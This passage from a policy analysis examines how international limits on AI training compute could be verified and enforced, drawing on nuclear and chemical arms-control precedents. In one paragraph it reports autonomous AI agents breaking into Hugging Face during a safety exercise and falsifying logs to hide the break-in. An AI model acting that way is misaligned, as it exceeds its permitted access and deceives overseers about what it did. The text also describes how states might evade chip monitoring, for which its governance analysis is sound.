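Better evidence would come from cases where monitoring changed for reasons unrelated to what the parties wanted. INF inspections, for example, stopped in May 2001 because the negotiators had set that date in 1987, and the American accusations about the 9M729 missile came later. This timing fits the idea that inspections had discouraged cheating, but the inspections were never meant to measure new missiles, and Russia had also grown less attached to the treaty.

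A more promising approach is to compare what a government did under inspection with what it did elsewhere. In the 1980s Iraq did not divert its declared reactor fuel while it worked on enrichment elsewhere at the same site, and North Korea kept its plutonium plants frozen while, according to the United States, it pursued enrichment in secret. A general wish to comply cannot explain these differences within each country. Monitoring seems to have protected what it covered, and the cheating moved elsewhere. Other motives mattered too, since North Korea was receiving fuel oil in return for the freeze, and Iraq set out to divert its declared fuel after it invaded Kuwait.

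Governments' interests also matter. Neither superpower faced inspectors under the Biological Weapons Convention, yet only the Soviet Union is known to have kept a large biological weapons programme. By 2022 Russia no longer honoured New START's inspection rules, though they were the same as in 2019. Verification can affect what a government does, but only for as long as the government allows it.

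The CFE treaty might allow a sharper test. Ordinary Soviet tank regiments were open to routine inspection, while naval infantry and coastal defence units were open only to challenge inspections. If satellite pictures showed that Moscow's declarations were less accurate for the coastal units, that would suggest that routine inspections had made the other declarations more accurate. But Moscow chose which units to exempt from routine inspection, and it may have picked those where it already had something to hide.

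## How limits on AI computing could be monitored

Companies use the data centres that train AI systems for ordinary business, and these centres hold secrets that a rival would like to steal. Both features have made other technologies hard to verify. No treaty limits these data centres yet, but suppose that two rival states agree to declare every AI training run that uses more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and to let each other monitor those runs. In training, thousands of chips process huge amounts of data for weeks or months, gradually adjusting the billions of numbers, known as weights, that make up a model. Running the finished model, to answer questions or do other work, is called inference.

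In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker made an early case that states could verify limits on AI computing. He studied how governments had checked nuclear agreements and concluded that, with enough preparation, AI would pose problems no worse than those they had already managed. That would take substantial preparation, including developing secure ways to inspect AI chips, which did not yet exist.

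Two longer studies then examined the methods in detail. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that powerful AI built under current conditions would probably kill everyone. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describes six "layers" of monitoring. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, recorders on the cables between them, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Each layer, once fully developed, is meant to verify an agreement on its own. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get round the technical layers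 until engineers have done much more work on them.

### Why proposals start from chips

A large training run needs thousands of specialised chips in one or more buildings, and inspectors can count them. Training also requires algorithms, data and electricity, but these are harder to track because algorithms and data fit on a small drive and electricity has many other uses.

Few companies can make those chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. Three firms make the fast memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Scher and Thiergart estimate that fewer than 20 factories make leading AI chips. Inspectors could watch those factories and follow each new chip to a data centre.

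According to Baker and colleagues, the monitoring state would then have to check four things: whether the other side has described its declared runs accurately, whether those runs obey the rules, whether declared data centres are also doing undeclared work, and whether there are data centres it has not declared. A state that wants to cheat will do so where monitoring is weakest, so strong inspections at declared sites achieve little if it can build a secret one.

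### What the threshold catches

A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, spends much of its time waiting for data. If it does useful work 40 per cent of the time, then in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, it performs

10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.46 × 10²¹ operations.

Dividing 10²⁶ by that figure gives about 29,000 chips. A patient government could do the same work with 8,000 chips in a year.

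Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. If efficiency triples every year, a model that once took 10²⁶ operations to train would take a ninth as many two years later, which about 3,200 chips could perform in 100 days. After four years, about 360 chips could train it in the same time. Faster chips would reduce these numbers further.

Tripling each year is close to the best-known estimate. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues found that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, or fell by a factor of 2.8 a year. Their range for the halving time was five to 14 months. Across that range, the run in the example would need between 1,000 and 9,000 chips after two years. The estimate is based on how well models predict text, so it does not count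 gains from methods used to improve a model after its main training.

The parties could leave the threshold at 10²⁶ and miss increasingly capable models, or lower it each year and have to monitor smaller companies and buildings that are harder to find. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set limits. Two would ban training above 10²⁷ operations and one above 10²⁵. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues, has the strictest limit, 10²⁴. At the speeds in the example, 290 chips would reach that limit in 100 days. Baker and colleagues doubt that any fixed limit can hold indefinitely. They see monitoring as a way to learn what the newest models can do, and to prepare defences, before many others can build them.

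Computing used after training is a separate problem. A model often gives better answers if it works through a problem at length or makes many attempts and keeps the best. A developer could train a model with half the threshold amount, declare nothing, and then use ten times as much computing on each answer. Developers can also improve an existing model with further training that takes far less computing than the original run. Scher and Thiergart expect much of the danger to come from these two sources, so the draft treaty sets a separate limit of 10²³ operations for further training. But nobody has an equally simple limit for inference, the computing used to run a model, because a million harmless conversations may use more of it than one dangerous project.

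### Counting and locating chips

The simplest way to check a declaration is to visit the data centre. Inspectors would count the chips there, compare serial numbers with a register, and install cameras to show whether anyone later removes or swaps them. They could also watch everything that goes in and out, as American inspectors did at the Votkinsk missile plant. Scher and Thiergart think governments could start most of this within a year using existing technology. These measures would reveal the size and layout of a site but not what the chips are computing.

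New chips are easier to track than old ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. Another 1.1 million were in China, and the remaining 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that further research would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. That is enough for more than thirty of the 29,000-chip runs in the example, so a government could break the agreement by hiding only a small part of them.

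A chip can also help verify its own location. In a ping-based check, a server sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. A signal in an optical cable travels about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 km, because the signal has to travel both ways. Servers in several places can narrow down the location. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but to make it seem nearer, he would have to extract the secret key that the chip uses to sign replies. He could then put the key in a computer at the declared address and move the chip. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips would protect their keys from a capable government.

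*Tracking AI Chips* (2026), by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, studied such checks as a way to catch smugglers who break American export controls. It found that combining pings with physical inspections was the most practical method and would produce useful leads at a feasible cost. CSET also warned that the method's shortcomings had received too little attention.

This method is ahead of the others because of American politics. The Chip Security Act, still a bill in late 2026, would require chipmakers to track their advanced processors and tell the government if they suspect any have reached a prohibited user, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. In March the US semiconductor industry's trade association called the bill's requirements untested and potentially unworkable. But Bill Foster, a congressman who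 supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet the requirements (Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026)). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

Nvidia then announced in late November that some foreign cloud companies would have to use its location tool, Fleet Intelligence. The tool already covers more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. That is about half a per cent of Epoch AI's count. Tracking these chips is also easier than verifying a treaty, because Nvidia made them and the customers want to keep buying more. A government cheating on a treaty would own the building where the chips were kept, control the network and have good engineers.

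### Finding undeclared sites

A government that kept 29,000 chips off the register would still have to power and cool them. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that a site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment, although the chips fit into about 2,000 square metres. At that rate, 29,000 chips would draw about 29 megawatts. In the United States, 43 per cent of very large commercial buildings have a cooling tower but only 3 per cent of smaller ones do, so a row of towers beside a small building stands out in a satellite photograph.

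A data centre with 1,000 chips has cooling units like those on a hospital or hotel. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air conditioning. Joshua Clymer's software for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10,000-chip limit depends on this one analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

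The run in the example would therefore be visible today, but an equivalent run in two years would use about three megawatts and might not be. A cheater could also hide a run today by spreading 29,000 chips over nine sites of 3,200 each and linking them with long-distance cables. Training across distant sites is slower and less efficient, but engineers are improving it. Koopmanschap and Barten also think a government that worked at concealment might hide a single site of 10,000 chips or more.

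Electricity records have similar limits. Data centres, unlike most offices, use power steadily day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. The United States alone has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines, some of which draw hundreds of megawatts. Utility records can help identify buildings to investigate, but only if the suspected state allows access to the records.

Monitors may learn of a secret site from the people who built it. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini, according to Baker and colleagues, who note that such lists probably leave out construction workers and suppliers. A treaty could guarantee staff regular private meetings with inspectors, and protect and perhaps pay those who report violations. It could also let inspectors question staff on agreed topics only, to protect other secrets.

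A secret programme that employs many people will not necessarily leak, as the Soviet biological weapons programme showed. A secret AI project could be much smaller, and it will need fewer people as AI systems take over more of the programming. Intelligence agencies can look for such a project without the other side's permission, but they are often reluctant to reveal their sources and methods, as they were in the dispute over Russia's 9M729 missile.

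*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) accepts that some small secret data centres may escape detection. Monitoring would still keep forbidden methods off the largest sites, which is more useful if the most dangerous models need the most chips.

### Checking what declared chips are doing

Most of the world's AI chips will be in known buildings and used for permitted work. Monitors will have to confirm this without learning the owners' secrets.

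One way to prevent large-scale training is to limit how fast chips can exchange data. Chips that train a model together have to exchange enormous amounts of it, while chips that only answer questions send out little more than text. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of perhaps 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between them. If a group's outside link carried 10 megabytes a second, the group could still send out 50,000 word fragments a second, at 200 bytes each. But to train a model of 100 billion weights together with other groups, it would have to exchange an adjustment to every weight, thousands of times. At two bytes per adjustment, each exchange would involve 200 gigabytes and take more than five hours. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take a single group about 62 years.

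Inspectors could confirm the limit by looking at the cables and network equipment, without seeing any code, so this is one of the few methods that reveal almost nothing. But the limit would slow down legal services that send images or video, and a cheater might find a way to train that exchanges much less data.

Inspectors could also monitor a chip from outside by measuring its power use. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded the electricity flowing into a single Nvidia H200 chip as it ran 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. From five seconds of data, their software could distinguish training from inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. They then tried four ways of disguising training as inference. For three of them, an improved version of the software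 detected at least 99 per cent of the training, without having been trained on the disguise being tested.

This result is encouraging for a laboratory test, but a real operator would have months to invent a fifth disguise, and a data centre has thousands of chips. The measurement also cannot show whether a training run is above the threshold, because a small legal run may look the same as part of a large illegal one.

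To learn more, the monitor has to check the computation itself. The operator would log what its chips did and save copies of the model at regular intervals during training. The monitor would pick a few intervals at random, repeat the calculation from one saved copy to the next, and check that the result matched. Yonadav Shavit set out a version of this method in 2023. It gives good evidence that a declared run took place as described, but whoever repeats the calculation has to handle the code, data and weights, which are a developer's most valuable assets. The two states would need a small computing centre that both trusted, where the monitor controlled the machines and the owner controlled what left the building. Nobody has built one. Operators may also be able to forge saved copies that pass the test, and repeating a calculation on the same kind of chip does not always give identical results.

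Repeating the declared work does not show that the chips did nothing else. To check for undeclared work, Baker and colleagues propose that the monitor use power readings and other measurements to estimate how much computing a site did, then subtract the amount the site declared. The remainder resembles the material unaccounted for at a nuclear plant, and measurement error can make it just as hard to interpret. The run in the example takes 2.9 million chip-days. At a site with 100,000 chips, a measurement error of 10 per cent could hide the work of 10,000 chips, which would finish the run in about 290 days. If efficiency had improved ninefold, they would need only about 32 days.

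Recorders on the cables could narrow the error by showing what data the chips receive and send. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose placing a device on every connection between a data centre and the outside world. The device computes hashes of all the data that passes through it. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data but does not reveal the contents. The monitor keeps the hashes and can later pick some at random and require the operator to produce the original data at a secure site. If the operator had falsified one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of catching at least one false record.

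To address the problem of who builds the device, each side would rely on its own equipment, and a simple optical splitter would let the operator see everything the monitor receives. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration model in a few months. The device would not stop secret work inside the data centre, but it would make it hard to send the results out over the network. Guards would still have to stop people from carrying the results out on a drive.

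The most thorough method, attestation, uses the chips themselves. A security feature can restrict a chip to approved basic software, which could then produce a signed certificate stating which program ran on which data. If it worked, the monitor would get an exact record without seeing any secrets. Leading chips already have some of the necessary features, but Baker and colleagues point out that researchers have often broken similar ones. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's products of this type. A flaw in the hardware may be impossible to repair, and replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion. Neither the United States nor China would easily trust chips that the other had designed.

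A compromise is to put a separate security processor beside each AI chip, inside a case that destroys the chip if anyone opens it. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. The security processor would be simpler than an AI chip and so easier for both sides to examine, though they would need millions of them.

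### Certifying what a model can do

The parties might also want to know how dangerous a declared model is, for example whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. The owner could cheat by submitting a weaker model for testing than the one it uses. To prevent this, the monitor could require the weights to have the same hash in the training log, in the test and in the data centres that run the model.

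The test would run on chips with a protected area that runs only a program both sides have approved and releases only the result, so the owner and the monitor would not have to show each other the model or the test questions. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried confidential testing of this kind in a pilot with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that develops privacy software. Because the developer cooperated, the pilot did not test whether the chips could resist a hostile developer.

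The tests are the bigger difficulty, because a secure test can prove that a model got a certain score but not that the score means the model is safe. MIRI's *Summary* of its report, published in March 2026, says that AI was still advancing faster than evaluators' ability to measure it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests also monitoring how people use a model, with software that scans every request and answer for forbidden research. That would address the gap left by a training threshold, but it would expose users' private work and cover only chips that the monitors already know about.

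The table shows how far each method had come by late 2026.

| Method | What it would prove | What it would expose | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain records | Who should have each chip | Customers and orders | Proposed; no international register |
| Inspections and cameras | Declared chips are present | Size and layout of a site | Technically ready; no agreement |
| Location software | Roughly where a chip is | Customers' locations | Deployed commercially; not proven against states |
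| Satellites and power records | Large sites exist | Building exteriors; other firms' power use | Deployed; weak below 10 megawatts |
| Limits on network speed | Groups of chips cannot train together | Almost nothing | Proposed, using existing equipment |
| Power sensors | Training or inference | Patterns of activity | Prototyped on one chip |
| Re-running samples | Declared work took place | Code, data and weights, at a secure site | Research methods; no shared site |
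| Network recorders | Traffic matches the log | Hashes, plus sampled data at a secure site | Designed, not built |
| Attestation by chips | Which program ran on which data | Very little, if secure | Basic features deployed; full version proposed |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Whatever a witness knows | Whatever a witness says | Common in industry; no treaty programme |
| Confidential model tests | A score belongs to a given model | The score | Piloted with a willing developer |

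A treaty signed now would have to rely mostly on inspectors, cameras, satellites and witnesses, with limits on network speed if the parties could accept them. These methods are much like those of the INF Treaty and START. They can establish where most chips are, but are less useful for showing what the chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart point out that more access can often make up for missing technology, so a government that wanted an agreement enough could let inspectors stay in its data centres. Judging by the earlier treaties, though, governments seldom want an agreement enough to allow that much access.

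### Chips, plutonium and missiles

Writers on AI treaties often compare chips with the uranium and plutonium that the IAEA tracks. The comparison works well for production, because both are hard to make, only a few organisations can make them, and the plants are large. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, no country could secretly build a factory for leading AI chips today, whereas Iraq and Iran did build secret nuclear plants. Chips can also carry serial numbers, as mobile missiles did under START, so a single unlisted chip in a data centre would be a violation.

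A large training run also takes time. An inspector who checked every month would catch a 100-day run before it was half finished. The IAEA applies the same principle, timely detection, to nuclear material. But if training efficiency tripled every year, the computing needed for the same result would fall by two thirds annually, while the IAEA's estimate of the plutonium needed for a bomb does not. After two years, the same 29,000 chips would finish in 11 days, and monthly inspections could miss the run.

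Civilian use is a bigger obstacle. Cankaya and colleagues consider computing power much more "dual-use" than nuclear material. Banks, hospitals, shops and armies all use AI chips, so AI computing probably belongs in Vaynman and Volpe's "dead zone", alongside cyber weapons and modern biotechnology. Counting chips would at least expose few secrets, because an inspector can read a serial number without learning what the chip computes.

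Chips can also be switched quickly from permitted to prohibited uses. A data centre can run a model for customers in the morning and train a prohibited one on the same machines in the afternoon, so passing one inspection is little evidence of compliance the next day. A missile plant, by contrast, needs weeks to switch products, and someone may notice. An AI treaty would also have to cover far more items. The INF Treaty's parties destroyed fewer than 3,000 missiles, while an AI treaty would begin with more than 20 million chips, many of them in private hands.

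AI differs most from nuclear arms in the finished product. Each plutonium bomb needs its own plutonium, and flight tests reveal a hidden missile. A model with a trillion weights takes up about two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone who copies it has a model as good as the original, can test it unobserved, and needs far fewer chips to run it than its developer needed to train it. Monitoring chips can help prevent a state from making such a model, but it cannot undo the leak of an existing one.

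AI monitoring might expose fewer secrets than nuclear inspections do. A person who walks through a missile base can't help seeing other things, but a computer can in principle check a log and report only "yes" or "no". Much of the technical research aims to make this possible, which would remove the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman say makes arms control rare. It would require hardware that both sides trust, and neither the United States nor China has such hardware yet.

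## Settling disputes and answering violations in an AI agreement

Suppose the agreement from the previous section is in force, with its declaration threshold of 10²⁶ operations. One side has a registered data centre with 29,000 chips and has declared no training run there. Power readings suggest that the chips have been training something for 30 days. Nobody has broken the agreement yet, because even if the chips are all training a single model, they have used only about 3 × 10²⁵ operations and will not reach the threshold for another 70 days.

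### From a question to a judgment

The monitors would first ask the host government for an explanation. The government would ask the company that owns the chips, and might reply that the company is training several smaller models, each well below the threshold. If the monitors doubted this, engineers from both sides would meet in a consultative commission to work out what the readings mean. The monitors could then request managed access, for example to repeat a sample of the calculations at a secure site. Finally, someone would have to judge whether the host was breaking the agreement, and the other government would have to respond.

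Daley would give much of this work to a technical secretariat run by both governments. It would receive narrowly defined records of chip use, compare them with the chip inventories, and request access if they did not match. The governments would agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and on its consequences. That might avoid a quarrel like Washington's over whether the Krasnoyarsk radar was a "material breach".

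A joint body can deadlock, however. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) notes that the START commissions decided everything by consensus, so an accused government could block any finding against it. The IAEA's board can outvote the accused, and 13 of its 35 seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology. If an AI body copied this arrangement, the United States and China would always have seats, but other countries' votes would settle many disputes between them, which neither is likely to welcome.

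Past disputes also moved slowly compared with AI training. The table shows how far a 100-day run would have got if each procedure had started on day 30.

| Procedure | Time allowed or taken | State of the run at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons challenge inspection (never used) | Up to 8½ days | Day 39 |
| Iran deal: access to an undeclared site | 24 days | Day 54 |
| Iran deal: complaint to sanctions | 65 days | Day 95 |
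| CFE dispute over Soviet naval units | 7 months | Finished over four months earlier |
| Krasnoyarsk: accusation to admission | 6 years | Finished almost six years earlier |

Only the first two procedures would leave much time to act. If an equivalent run took only 11 days, as it might within two years, even the chemical treaty's timetable would use up most of that time. Daley points out that discovering a run after someone has trained and copied the model is informative but comes too late to serve as a warning. He therefore wants monitors to check records during training and to have a fast way to challenge a suspicious run.

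The host could also pause the run while the two sides talked, much as a base under New START had to stop moving missiles once inspectors had named it. A pause would be fairly cheap. If 29,000 chips cost about $30,000 each, or $870 million in total, and last four years, each idle day wastes about $600,000. An inspection of eight and a half days would waste about $5 million, not counting the building and staff. After the pause, the company could resume the run from its last saved copy, and the accuser could compensate it if the suspicion proved wrong.

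### Excuses the host might offer

Chayes and Chayes would expect the host to have an innocent explanation. An obvious one is that the rules are unclear, because a training run is harder to define than a missile. A company might train a model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, stop for a month, and then continue from the saved copy with another 6 × 10²⁵. Or two companies might each do half the work. Daley expects disputes over how to add up the operations in such distributed runs.

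The commission could rule that all the computing that went into a model counts, no matter who did it or when. But then a small firm that slightly adjusts someone else's large model could exceed the threshold while doing little computing itself. The commission would need an exception for such firms, and a cheater would try to qualify for it. Even so, a ruling would help, because afterward a government could no longer claim to have misunderstood the rule.

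The host might also say that it did not know what the company was doing. This excuse is more believable for AI than it would have been for a missile factory. In July 2026, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* says that the agents falsified logs to try to hide the break-in. A company may therefore not know what its own systems are doing, and a false record does not prove that its government lied. VOA quotes Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, as saying that the US and Chinese governments would first need rules requiring companies to report serious incidents.

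This excuse would not last long. Once the monitors have identified a building that draws 29 megawatts, the host government can send officials or cut off its power. If the run continues for another week, the government has chosen to allow it.

Finally, the host might say that the rules no longer fit the technology. Some newer methods use most of their computing to have a model attempt problems and only a small part to adjust its weights. The host could argue that only the adjustments count as training. According to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, the chemical treaty's procedures from 1997 still largely work, but AI capabilities change every six to 24 months, so AI inspection rules would need continual revision.

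If changing the rules required consensus, one country could keep a loophole open. Wasil and colleagues report accusations that Russia has blocked updates to the control lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinates export controls on arms and dual-use technology. An AI agreement could let technical staff amend definitions unless a party objects within, say, 30 days. Governments would probably accept this for definitions but not for the threshold itself.

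### If a short lead might last

None of these remedies helps if the host wants the model more than the agreement. Daley concedes that a large enough lead in AI might be lasting and decisive. A government that expected to win such a lead would have no reason to give its rival early warning. His proposal therefore assumes that both governments doubt a small lead would last.

The punishment model from earlier sections shows how demanding this assumption is. As an invented example, suppose that cheating costs a government all future cooperation, worth 76 in present value. An undeclared model is worth 10 if rivals soon catch up and 1,000 if they never do. A government with a lasting lead no longer needs anyone's cooperation, so the penalty costs it nothing. If p is the chance of a lasting lead, cheating pays when

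10(1 − p) + 1,000p > 76(1 − p).

This holds once p is above about 6 per cent. Doubling the penalty raises that threshold only to 12 per cent. But if the monitors have a 90 per cent chance of stopping the run before it finishes, and the government loses the same cooperation either way, cheating is worthwhile only when p is above about 70 per cent. When the prize is this large, interrupting a run deters much more than punishing it afterwards.

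Some proposals would interrupt training runs by force. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a strategy called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which the threat of attacks on AI infrastructure deters any power from trying to dominate the others. The attacks on Iran suggest that carrying out such a threat could make verification harder, since they ended the inspections and the IAEA lost track of the uranium. A copied model would be even easier to hide than uranium.

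A peaceful version would give each country a key that the other's AI chips need to keep running. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, mentions such proposals but assumes that the parties have no such keys. In that case, he writes, the main reason to comply is that a violation would damage a country's reputation. That seems a weak restraint on a government that expects to be permanently ahead.

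If neither the United States nor China is confident of winning the AI race, both may want early warning, which could make an agreement more attractive. Finke puts the American lead at about seven months, and VOA quotes Chris McGuire, a former American security official, as saying that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. But McGuire thinks the close competition makes talks harder.

### Secrecy, doubt and demands for access

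Daley's central argument is that the usual problems of verification make one another worse. A government that fears spying limits what monitors can see, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use that doubt to demand a stricter standard. Meeting this standard requires more access, which makes the first government more afraid of spying.

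In the invented case, the host might offer only a certificate that the run is below the threshold. Critics abroad would ask how anyone could trust it and demand the training logs. The host would refuse because the logs would reveal how often the company runs experiments and how reliable its chips are.

Daley argues that better AI can speed up this cycle. Software that detects a hidden run can also be used to infer military plans from harmless-looking data. The host has to consider what a rival might learn from stored records using the software available in ten years, so better monitoring could make the host less willing to sign.

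Daley's main remedy is "filterability". The monitoring system should separate the answer about compliance from everything else, and the host should be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. Before anyone relies on the system, experts should test what information it leaks when a monitor asks many questions or combines the answers with other information. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six limited tasks, but Daley says nobody has shown that this works for a whole agreement against a hostile government. Filterability also can't limit what governments learn separately through spies and satellites.

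He also wants neutral experts to use methods both sides have accepted to test claims about how a country might cheat. He cites the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades testing methods that later became part of the monitoring system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. An AI group would have to work in much shorter cycles.

The cycle is plausible, but past negotiations suggest that governments can break it. The United States cut back its demands in the INF talks after realising that Soviet inspectors would get the same rights. Governments may therefore demand less access when they have to grant the same access themselves. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union avoided the problem by leaving underground tests out of the Partial Test Ban Treaty. An AI agreement could similarly cover only the largest data centres, although training may soon need far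 fewer chips.

### Alarms that need no accuser

Countries have avoided challenge inspections partly because requesting one means publicly accusing another country. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that monitoring equipment trigger inspections automatically. They studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. The parties did the inspecting in 95 per cent of cases under bilateral treaties, and international inspectors did it in about 47 per cent of cases under multilateral treaties. International inspectors also used remote monitoring eight or nine times as often as the parties did.

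They therefore suggest a new international body modelled on the OPCW, with a network that collects data on electricity, chip exports and cloud computing. An unusual pattern would automatically trigger an inspection. In the hypothetical case, the power readings would be enough to trigger one, so no government would have to risk embarrassment or reveal how it found out.

False alarms would be a serious problem. Say the network checks 1,000 data centres every week and wrongly flags 1 per cent of them. That makes ten false alarms a week, or 520 a year, more than twice the number of industry visits the OPCW made a year before the pandemic. If one site cheated that year, more than 99 per cent of the alarms would still be false. Making the system less sensitive would reduce false alarms but miss more cheating, so inspectors would do better to answer most alarms with a written question and visit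 only sites that gave no good explanation.

They would also need people who could judge the answers. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the salaries of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also loses expertise because it limits its staff to seven years of service.

Automatic alarms would not settle who judges a violation or what happens afterwards. No country has ever requested a challenge inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that governments avoid them when the suspect has a powerful protector, but governments have not requested them against unprotected suspects either. Syria had many accusers, but Russia's veto kept the Security Council from punishing it.

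### Penalties short of withdrawal

A violation need not end the agreement. Wider inspection is the mildest response and probably the most useful, because it reduces the doubt that caused the dispute and places little burden on an innocent country. In the invented case, the host might have to let monitors watch the data centre continuously for a year. Daley suggests closer inspection of this kind, and suspending access to markets as a stronger penalty.

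Cutting off chips as a next step would not stop a run on chips the host already has, and it is a weak threat if the supply is already restricted. In November 2026 the United States tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the most advanced chip China could buy under licence was Nvidia's second-tier H200, and that China had ordered few of them while it tried to build its own (reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). For a cut-off to be a serious threat, the United States would first have to sell China more chips under the agreement.

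China could respond by restricting mineral exports. It had suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and the suspension was due to expire in late November, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. China's commerce ministry had already threatened countermeasures over the new chip restrictions.

Both governments can therefore impose penalties that hurt, but they already use these penalties in a wider trade dispute. A country has little reason to comply if it expects the same restrictions either way, as Iraq did under sanctions. The parties would need to reserve specific trade measures for violations and promise to lift them once the violator complied.

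### How the agreement would end

The last response is withdrawal, but an agreement may also end because it has achieved its purpose. Finke looked at eight cases, including the ABM Treaty, the NPT and the Paris climate agreement, and found that none stated the conditions under which the treaty would end completely. He distinguishes a termination condition, which ends the agreement, from a relaxation condition, which raises the limit on training.

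A good condition would show accurately whether AI had become safe enough, and all parties would be able to check it, but these aims conflict. A fixed date is easy to check but doesn't depend on whether AI is safe, and developers could spend the final months preparing to race. A safety test is more relevant but easier to misjudge. Finke describes one in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output. None succeeded in all ten test cases, but when the developers opened the test to the public, several people succeeded within five days.

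Finke therefore recommends a five-year training limit, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing it. These would have to cover AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions within the five years, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end.

The proposal sensibly sets limits before anyone knows exactly when to lift them, but any government that wanted to be free of them could refuse every proposed condition and every extension. The limit would also become less restrictive as training became more efficient. If efficiency tripled each year, a run of 10²⁶ operations after five years would achieve what had required 243 times as much computing at the start. Finke accepts that a fixed limit would not stop progress, so the organisation would need the power to lower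 it.

A party could leave earlier, with four months' notice, if extraordinary events required it. Finke chose that period because the fastest construction of a leading data centre took about as long, and he wanted the parties to stay ahead of a country outside the agreement. But short notice gives the remaining parties less time to react when a partner leaves. A government could prepare its chips and data during the notice period and start training as soon as its withdrawal took effect.

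Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider could catch up, partly because of the "relative success" of the Washington Naval Treaty. That treaty is an odd precedent because it had compliance problems and let any party end it after a minimum period, with two years' notice.

### Critics of the nuclear analogy

Many of these ideas come from nuclear arms control, and some researchers doubt that they suit AI. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and summarised the critics' objections. Critics point out that AI has many civilian uses and is hard to detect, that private companies develop much of it, and that experts disagree about its dangers and how fast it will advance.

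Fujimoto and Benz (2026) add in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards. Nobody can measure in the same way whether an AI system will cause harm. This objection is strong against an agreement that limits what AI systems can do, but weaker against one that limits computing power, because inspectors can count chips. However, computing power is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is.

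Hatz replies that the nuclear analogy can be useful even where the two technologies differ, because learning that a policy would fail for AI is also a lesson. That is true, but it makes the analogy hard to fault, since both success and failure count in its favour. The analogy is more persuasive when it warns of a specific mistake. After the Second World War, the United States proposed international control of nuclear technology under the Baruch Plan. According to a study Hatz cites, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. China might see a training limit the same way if the United States proposed it while ahead in AI.

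Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for AI arms control. They recommend starting with confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness rather than agreed limits.

### What governments and companies had agreed by December 2026

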